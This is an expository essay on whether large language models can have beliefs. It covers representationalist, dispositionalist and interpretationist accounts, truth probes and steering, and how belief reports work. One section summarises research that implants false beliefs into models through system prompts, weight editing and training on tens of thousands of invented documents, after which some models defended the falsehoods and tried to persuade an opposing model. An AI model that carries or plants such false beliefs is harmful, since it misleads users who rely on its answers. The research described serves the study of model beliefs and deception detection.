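# Whether language models can hold beliefs, and how reports of belief depend on facts the reporter cannot see

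## Belief, reports of belief, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue other text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs, and users readily talk about them as they would about people, saying that the model thinks the meeting is on Thursday or believes the file is missing. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk can be literally true. They disagree partly about what a thing must be like inside, or how it must behave, to have beliefs. They also disagree about the sentences that report beliefs, since "X believes that p" can be true or false because of facts that the person saying it does not know. This problem with reports is much older than computers and also arises when people talk about human beliefs.

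### Belief and its content

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. In everyday English, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, "I believe that..." often signals either faith-like conviction or uncertainty. The philosophical sense implies neither, and it covers ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk.

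The content of a belief is what the person believes. Speakers usually state it in a that-clause, and it can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same content, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do, and people can take different attitudes to the same content. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), one person may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another may doubt it, and a third may believe it.

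Belief and desire play different roles in action and fail in different ways. Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Neither the desire nor the belief would have got her there alone. If the fridge turns out to be empty, her belief was mistaken, but her desire was only unsatisfied.

Most beliefs are out of mind most of the time. A person who thinks plaid ties are hideous has that standing belief all year, but it is occurrent only while the person is attending to it. Some beliefs may never have come to mind. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, though nobody has considered all of these.

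People also hold beliefs with more or less confidence. Decision theorists measure this degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and often tie it to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one. Lotteries pose a problem for the view that full belief is just a high credence. A woman with one lottery ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet fully believe that her son is at school, even though she is less confident of that.

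### Three accounts of what it takes to believe

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner state with the right content and causal role. The state must be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, took these states to be sentences in a language of thought, though other representationalists compare them to maps.

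Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, react and think as believers typically do, whatever mechanism produces those dispositions. On this view, someone believes that there is beer in the fridge if she is disposed to go there when she wants one, say "yes" when asked if there is any, and feel surprised if she finds none.

According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is roughly rational. Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour "the intentional stance", accepted that his view implies a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

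The accounts disagree about people whose words and habits conflict. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes a man who says, confidently and sincerely, that men and women are intellectually equal, and who would passionately defend the claim in a debate. Yet he may feel surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment at a meeting, and he needs more evidence to conclude that a woman is smart than that a man is. Representationalists tend to say that he has two contradictory beliefs, perhaps stored in different parts of his mind and retrieved on different occasions. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, considers him an in-between case because he fits the profile of an egalitarian in some respects but not in others. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) says more generally that in such cases it is not quite right either to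 ascribe the belief or to deny it. An interpretationist would look for the beliefs and desires that best predict both what the man says and how he reacts. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, allowed that two incompatible sets might predict equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which set he really has.

Representationalists object that dispositionalism describes a pattern without explaining its causes. A stored representation would explain how a belief leads to action and why people can usually say what they believe. Schwitzgebel answers that there is no good evidence that every belief has a matching representation behind it, and he compares belief to extraversion, which doesn't require an inner switch set to "E". The dispute is hard to settle for humans, but it looks more tractable for language models because researchers can read and alter their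 internal states directly.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only in a borrowed sense or on strongly dispositionalist views, whereas language models might qualify under a wider range of theories. Which evidence matters depends on the theory. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a definition in Dennett's spirit, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models are coherent enough for such attributions to predict their behaviour well, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. That denial is hard for an interpretationist to defend but easier for a representationalist, for whom good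 prediction is at most a sign of the inner state that would make the attribution true.

### From text to the next token

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, which training sets. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a network handles text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. At the start that list is generic: "it" gets the same numbers in every sentence. Each layer then updates the numbers for every token by mixing in information from other tokens, with more weight on those that matter in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for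 "it" come to reflect "class". After the last layer the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model assigns each possible next token a probability based on all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", the token "be" will get most of the probability.

The program then chooses a token. It can always take the most probable one, but chatbots usually draw one at random according to the probabilities, often after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, a ratio of four to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio to sixteen to one, which raises "yes" to about 0.94. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, two to one, which lowers "yes" to about 0.67. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating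 until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question can give opposite answers even though the network computed the same probabilities both times.

These probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, so it would be a mistake to read them as credences. In a story about a liar, a model may well give "yes" a probability of 0.8 when "yes" is the false answer. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the gap between the probability of a token and a degree of belief in a proposition cannot be bridged.

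Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training. A representationalist looking for a model's belief about the text it is processing will look mainly at activations.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in text that is often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, developers train it further on example requests paired with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most advanced models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer.

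Some critics argue that because language models are pretrained to predict tokens, that is all they do, and so they cannot reason or believe. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The critics overlook posttraining and mistake a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner are right about this, but their point only rebuts a quick argument against belief in models and gives no argument for it.

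The context window is all the text that a model receives when it produces its next token: the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and perhaps documents or search results that the user never opened. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, usually the company offering the service, places at the start of the context window, often where the user can't see them. An instance is one running conversation. Many instances can share the same weights, but text that enters one does not automatically reach the others. If somebody pastes in a memo that moves a meeting to Thursday, that instance can say when the meeting is, while another instance has no information about the move.

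This makes models harder to describe than people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about belief in language models tend to run three questions together:

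- Does the system have a state of believing at all?
- What is that state about?
- When is a sentence that reports the state true?

An argument can apply to one of these without applying to the others. Some philosophers doubt that models have stable beliefs because the models' answers change with the wording of the prompt. They are questioning whether there is a state of believing. Others worry that a system trained only on text never connects the word "Paris" with the city. This worry is about content, and someone could share it while accepting that the model has inner states that work much as beliefs do.

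A belief report states what someone or something believes, as in "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown", and the person who utters it is the reporter. Reporters often rely on which sentences the believer accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses a principle that Saul Kripke named Disquotation. Under this principle, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. But people also report beliefs using sentences that the believer has never considered, and the principle doesn't cover those cases.

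Blumberg and Lederman (2020), in *Revisionist reporting*, give a case of this kind. Fred is in hospital. A nurse tells Jim and Jane that the doctor thinks anybody with blood type AB should avoid gluten and anybody with type O should eat it. Jim and Jane know that Fred has one of these two types, but not which. Jane remarks that the doctor might think Fred shouldn't eat gluten, depending on his blood type. Her remark is natural, even though nobody doubts that the doctor has beliefs and the nurse has said what the relevant ones are. The truth of "The doctor thinks Fred shouldn't eat gluten" depends on Fred's blood type, which Jane doesn't know. They explain this by saying that a belief report can be true when its that-clause follows from the believer's beliefs after those beliefs are revised by the true answer to some question that matters in the conversation. Here the question is what Fred's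 blood type is, and the doctor need not know the answer.

The reporters can even be wrong about the fact that makes their report true. In another of the paper's cases, Pete, a tennis expert, believes that every six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Jane and Jim think that Ann is five and that Pete's view is about five-year-olds. When Jane says that Pete believes Ann can learn in ten lessons, Blumberg and Lederman count her report as true because Ann is six. They therefore distinguish the mental relation that interests philosophers of mind from the relation that the word "believes" expresses in a given conversation. The second relation depends on the mental one, the question at issue, and the true answer to that question.

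One of the paper's reviewers doubted that such reports are true, because Jane would surely take her words back if someone replied that Pete doesn't even think Ann exists. Blumberg and Lederman answer that speakers would also back down from reports that philosophers widely accept as literally true. If a general says that the shortest man should charge first, soldiers who know that Shorty is the shortest can report that the general thinks Shorty should charge first, but they would waver if someone pointed out that the general has no idea who is shortest. Blumberg and Lederman concede that all these reports might be false and merely acceptable to make. In that case, Fred's blood type would determine whether the report is reasonable to make, and other examples would be needed to show that a report's truth can depend on a hidden fact, such as those where believer and reporter know one person under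 different names. When the report is about a language model, the fact the reporter lacks may be a line in the system prompt.

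## Belief as a state inside the model

According to representationalism, a language model has a belief only if some state inside it carries content and the model uses that state as people use their beliefs. When a model reads "Paris is in Spain", its activations may well represent Paris as being in Spain, but if the model goes on to correct the sentence, a representationalist would be unlikely to say that the model believed it.

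### Whether activations represent anything

Philosophers have proposed several conditions an inner state must meet to count as representing something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet all the main ones. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on the models' internals.

Informational theories require a state to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state. In other versions, the state only has to make p more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network with a language model's design that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not include the rules or show the board, yet the network learned to give legal moves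 high probabilities. Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

A sceptic can explain that result without supposing that the network represents a board. The moves so far determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from activations that only stored the moves. Causal theories, such as Fodor's, rule this out by requiring the state to help produce the system's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested for this by editing the activations to encode a different board. The network's predictions changed to match, even when this meant favouring moves that were illegal in the actual game, so the network was using the information the probes had decoded.

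Fodor also wanted a state's effects to resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence for this is mixed. Othello-GPT can pick out permissible moves on boards that no legal game could reach. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations in Llama 2 models represent roughly where cities are and when historical events happened. But other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules, and Berglund and colleagues found that models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are extremely complex and sensitive to context. Even if they are right, this counts against calling the representations beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be available for any inference to which it is relevant.

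According to structural theories, a representation must mirror the thing it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, examples that matched reddish colour names to numerical colour codes, and it could then match names to codes for blues. After examples of directions from the north and east of a grid, it answered correctly about the south and west. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the grid so that the direction words no longer had their usual meanings. The rotated grids illustrate a limit of structural theories. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a single structure can fit several different sets of things, so something else has to settle which of them the model's states are about.

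According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it was selected to track. Toads have perceptual states that represent small, dark, moving objects because toads whose states responded to such objects caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a similar kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training changes weights in a chosen direction. It is harder for this theory to establish what training selects for. Tracking the board helps to predict Othello moves, so a state that does this has an obvious function, but tracking truth helps to predict text only to the extent that people write true things. Where people keep repeating a falsehood, a state that tracked what they write would predict the text better than one that tracked the truth.

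Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, though they allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for representation to a small degree. They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

### How a truth probe works

A mind can represent things that it doubts, supposes or imagines. Researchers looking for belief therefore need to find a state that marks some contents as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this state as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to determine what it writes.

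Some researchers look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on it. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive payment. Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a model can answer questions about its beliefs without consulting any internal record of them, since it only has to give a reasonable answer that fits its training.

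To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and feed them to the model. For each statement they record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. They then fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ and b are the probe's parameters. Fitting adjusts these parameters to match the labels as closely as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence, so it can succeed only if the activations contain information correlated with truth.

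Suppose there are two activations, and fitting gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. "Paris is in France" produces the activations 1.5 and 0.5, so the score s is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is 0.88. "Paris is in Spain" produces 0.2 and 1.4, which gives a score of −1.5 and a p of 0.18. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a truth direction, along which the score rises fastest. Researchers can intervene on the model by shifting its activations along this direction, which they call steering. If they subtract 0.8 times the weights from the activations for "Paris is in France", the activations become −0.1 and 1.3, and the score falls from 2 to −2. The probe now gives the sentence a probability of 0.12. Researchers have to check the model's output to find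 out whether it also starts to behave as if Paris were somewhere else.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs would explain a model's success. The requirement may still seem odd, since people believe many falsehoods and a developer could deliberately train a model on lies. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that asking only for reasonable beliefs might be more appealing philosophically, but reasonableness is hard to test. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder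 subjects, such as monetary policy, for later.

Coherence requires the readings for different sentences to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a sentence and its negation should get opposite readings. The method must also work on combinations, such as two sentences joined by "and". A state can be coherent without being accurate. If a probe read off what would be true in a world where Napoleon won at Waterloo, its readings could be consistent, but many of those about later European history would be wrong.

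Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across subjects. If high values along some direction marked truths about cities but low values marked truths about numbers, a separate probe for each subject could be highly accurate, yet the state would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. A representationalist could reasonably reject it as a condition on belief itself, since inner states can have the right content and causal role without all being stored in the same format. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracks truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense.

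The use criterion is the closest to what representationalists mean by causal role. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. The researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence that the model had been relying on the representation. A probe that computed the Othello board from a stored list of moves could meet the accuracy criterion without meeting the use criterion. General tests of use are difficult to design because behaviour also depends on the system's goals. For example, a liar and an honest speaker can benefit equally from the same true beliefs while saying different things.

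### The early probes and negation

The first well-known truth probes each relied on one criterion. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained theirs for accuracy on labelled statements, with good results. Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labels and relied on coherence. Their method searches for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one but are not both one half.

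Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes scored this poorly even after some training on other negated sentences. The Burns method was fragile too, and Levinstein and Herrmann blamed its choice of target, because many properties besides belief are coherent in the required way.

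A later finding by Bürger and colleagues may explain this failure. They found two truth-related directions instead of one, as Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whatever their form. The other depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose that true affirmative statements score +1 on both directions and false ones score −1 on both. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the directions apart, so it may add the two scores. A true negated statement scores +1 on the general direction and −1 on the polarity-dependent one, so the sum is zero. The probe then does no better than chance, which is roughly what Levinstein and Herrmann observed.

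These failures were therefore stronger evidence against the early probes than against the idea that models have beliefs. They also showed that a probe's high accuracy means little when researchers haven't checked what else varies with truth in their data.

### Testing all four criteria at once

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer updates for every token) and on single attention heads (the components that move information from one token to another).

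Large models did well on accuracy, with readings that were strongly sensitive to truth. On use, steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next. Coherence was only moderate across models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it using calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often statements turn out true, and probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. On uniformity, training on varied data gave truth directions that held across subjects, with especially encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including what they call minimal functionalism.

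This is a clear advance on the early probes, but coherence, already a known problem, remains the biggest one. The uniformity result also depends on training the probe on varied data. If a common direction appears only under that condition, it may be one of several truth-related directions, and finding it with a probe does not show that the model relies on it in every subject.

Steering a model's activations hard in almost any direction can disturb its output, so researchers have to compare a probe's direction with unrelated ones. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict a model's final answer before it has written out any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering at right angles to it in every case, and the gap was widest in the larger models. But the unrelated directions had a noticeable effect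 too, and in a separate reasoning model neither kind of steering changed many answers. Directions associated with truth also differ in how well they steer, so a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the direction it found. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in an early layer of a LLaMA model, steering along the direction between two classes' average activations moved the truthfulness measure by −0.016 nats (units of log-probability), a tiny change the wrong way.

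### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* to measure what they call belief depth. An implanted belief is deep if the model applies it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents things learned in ordinary training.

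They implanted 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared three methods. The simplest was a system prompt asserting the falsehood. For each falsehood, they had another model write 20 such prompts and kept the most convincing one. The second method, mechanistic editing, directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true. These were mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

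One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and give a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompted and document-trained models used most of the falsehoods in tasks like these, while mechanistic editing did badly throughout.

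Of the two methods that had worked, document training held up better than prompting when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a passage that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the falsehood, while the document-trained models mostly kept defending it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. When the researchers implanted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken them.

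The exceptions mainly involved the most blatant falsehoods. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model resembles the man who defends sexual equality but is surprised by intelligent women. A dispositionalist could call both in-between cases, and a representationalist could say that each has two conflicting beliefs.

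Slocum and colleagues then applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, to the models' activations. The probe tended to classify the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except in the most blatant cases. It did this for the prompted models too, even though their apparent beliefs collapsed when challenged.

They therefore set a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics before testing them on the one left out. These probes were looking for any single direction that would put implanted falsehoods on one side and truths on the other. For falsehoods implanted through documents, success depended on plausibility:

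| Kind of falsehood | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

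Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that instead.

This experiment supports the representationalist view more strongly than a probe result alone would. The researchers changed only what the model had learned about ovens or concrete, and the change affected its code, estimates, arguments and activations. Producing such varied effects is a good part of a belief's causal role. Most of the support, though, comes from the document-trained models and the more plausible falsehoods.

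### Competing answers during reasoning

Researchers can also study how a model uses the information it holds by creating a conflict between what it has learned and what a user tells it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) followed such conflicts while models reasoned. The paper tests one of several proposed indicators of consciousness. This indicator requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. The paper does not claim that meeting this requirement shows that a model is conscious.

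The researchers gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of France?" together with a claim that the answer is New York. They recorded its activations at many steps and layers as it wrote out its reasoning. They then inserted each set into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's dominance is the share of the sampled activations that yielded it. If 60% yield "Paris" and 15% yield "New York", the difference in dominance is 0.45 in favour of Paris.

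When the prompt contained no false claim, the median difference on factual questions was 0.45 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.61 in Llama 3.3 70B. A bare assertion of the false answer lowered it to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia shifted the median further toward the false answer (−0.40 in Gemma and 0.20 in Llama) than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post (−0.22 and 0.27).

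To test for causal influence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the representation of whichever of two answers the model had not chosen. This raised that answer's score relative to the other's in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and direction, where chance would be 50%. They counted any such shift as a success, so these figures are not the share of cases in which the model changed its answer.

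The models could also report on these states to some extent. The researchers gave them 30 examples labelled with low, medium or high dominance, without explaining the labels, and asked them to label new cases. On factual questions, accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Llama did no better than chance. The researchers also injected activations for the false answer into Gemma without changing the text. Gemma then labelled that answer's dominance as high in 47% of factual cases, up from 17%.

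It is less clear that this measures belief. The method recovers a concept, such as Paris or New York, and a concept alone is neither true nor false. A model may have New York in its activations because it is arguing against that answer. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem, but in Gemma, mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence still lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.34. The study gives good evidence that certain internal states help determine the answer, but weaker evidence that they amount to taking something to be true.

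### What a truth probe might be reading

Researchers must label the statements they use to train a probe, so they can use only statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, among such statements, truth correlates with being easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists and being believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. Marks and Tegmark similarly warned, in a passage quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), that probes may find "not truth, but other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

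There is some evidence that probes for belief also pick up other features. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied partly on a feature for "normalness", such as being statistically typical or culturally conservative, and partly on one that responded to hypothetical scenarios. The labels researchers choose can also affect what they find. Friedman and Duede note that probes of Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

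One way to check whether a probe merely tracks popular opinion is to test it on common misconceptions. If the probe gives a misconception a low probability, it isn't tracking what most people say. It could still be tracking expert consensus, because researchers usually rely on experts to tell them which opinions are misconceptions. To separate belief from expert consensus too, they would need a case where evidence other than the probe shows that the model disagrees with the experts.

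The implanted falsehoods come close to such a case. The probes classified the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as true, though nobody outside the experiment thinks so. But the model had just been trained on tens of thousands of documents that made this claim, so the falsehood was the consensus in that material. The oven code and the budget estimates are better evidence, because the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it.

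Defenders of probes can also argue that a state plays the role of a belief if changing it changes the model's behaviour as a change of belief would. This is a good argument if the behaviour tested is varied enough. Answers to true-or-false questions are not enough on their own, because a state that tracks what people commonly say would also help a model predict text, and steering that state would change those answers in the same way.

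### Belief, acceptance and the need for behaviour

Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent and build every argument on it without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions and is consistent, and it may also cover many subjects and be true.

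Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. The lawyer drops her assumption when she gets home, although she has learned nothing new about the case. Friedman and Duede argue that present probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing suitable data for them would itself be a research problem. They want researchers to start by studying behaviour across many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes, and to use internal tools alongside this.

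Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told the model in some prompts to trust its own knowledge over the user's, and in others to treat the user as absolutely authoritative. These instructions contain no information about where the capital of France is, yet they moved Gemma's measure by about half a point, far more than the 0.18 difference between an encyclopedia and Reddit. The corresponding figures for Llama were 0.14 and 0.07. By Friedman and Duede's test, this looks more like acceptance than belief, but the evidence is not decisive, because a model could take the instruction as information about how reliable the user is.

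A representationalist can grant most of this argument. Friedman and Duede ask how researchers can find out what a state is, and researchers may need behaviour to identify a belief even if the belief is an inner state. Researchers can also run a probe in many settings, changing the stakes but keeping the evidence fixed, to see whether the reading changes. So present probes are coarse partly because of the experiments people have run with them. Goldstein and Levinstein would add that researchers have complete access to a model's internals, which they have never had with people.

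But researchers can have complete access to a model's numbers without knowing what they mean. Slocum and colleagues had the same access to the prompted and the document-trained models, and their ordinary probe gave similar readings for both. The two kinds of model responded differently only when someone argued with them. On Friedman and Duede's distinction, the prompted models had accepted that cakes bake at 450°F for as long as the conversation seemed to call for it, whereas the document-trained models had something much closer to a belief.

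## Belief as a pattern in what the model does

Friedman and Duede want researchers to use behaviour to find out what an inner state is. Interpretationists and dispositionalists hold that believing consists in showing the right pattern of behaviour, so they treat behaviour as more than evidence of belief.

### What pattern would be enough

Dennett wrote that anything whose behaviour observers can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

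Davidson set a stricter condition for belief than Dennett did. He argued that nobody can believe something without understanding that they might be wrong about it, and that this understanding requires having a language and interpreting other speakers. Dennett's chess machine would fail this condition. A chatbot that admits an error and explains where it went wrong at least behaves as if it understands that it can be wrong, though Davidson would also have asked what its words were about.

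Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Suppose a chatbot searches a folder for a user's report and finds nothing. The hypothesis that it believes the report is missing and wants to help predicts that it will tell the user, offer to look elsewhere, and not try to attach the report to an email. A rival hypothesis, that the chatbot only wants to produce likely text, is much less useful to an observer, who would have to know already which text was likely.

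This definition does not mention consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor any particular kind of inner state, and that it allows very simple creatures to have attitudes.

Dispositionalists disagree about whether conscious experience counts towards belief. Some count only dispositions to act, and *AI Wellbeing* finds that their view differs from interpretationism mainly in emphasis. Schwitzgebel also counts feelings, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty, so a system without experiences could match only part of his profile for a belief. He also differs from interpretationists in how he treats irrationality. They look for beliefs that make the behaviour roughly rational overall, while he compares the behaviour with what is typical of someone who has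 that particular belief, and typical believers are not always rational.

### Belief* and quasi-belief

Schwitzgebel suggests a weaker notion, belief*, for systems that behave and reason like believers but may feel nothing. A chatbot believes* that the report is missing if it is disposed to act and draw conclusions in the ways that go with that belief, whether or not it has any of the feelings. Language models could therefore literally believe* things even if they turn out to have no experiences.

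In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes the systems that users talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that p if observers can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief". Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or sentences in a language of thought, can therefore accept that a chatbot quasi-believes the report is missing.

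The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Ordinary human beliefs also meet the definition, so the prefix does not mean "fake". A model must still behave coherently enough to be interpreted, and an opponent could argue that models' answers are too unstable for them to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that current models have one, even if they are too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them.

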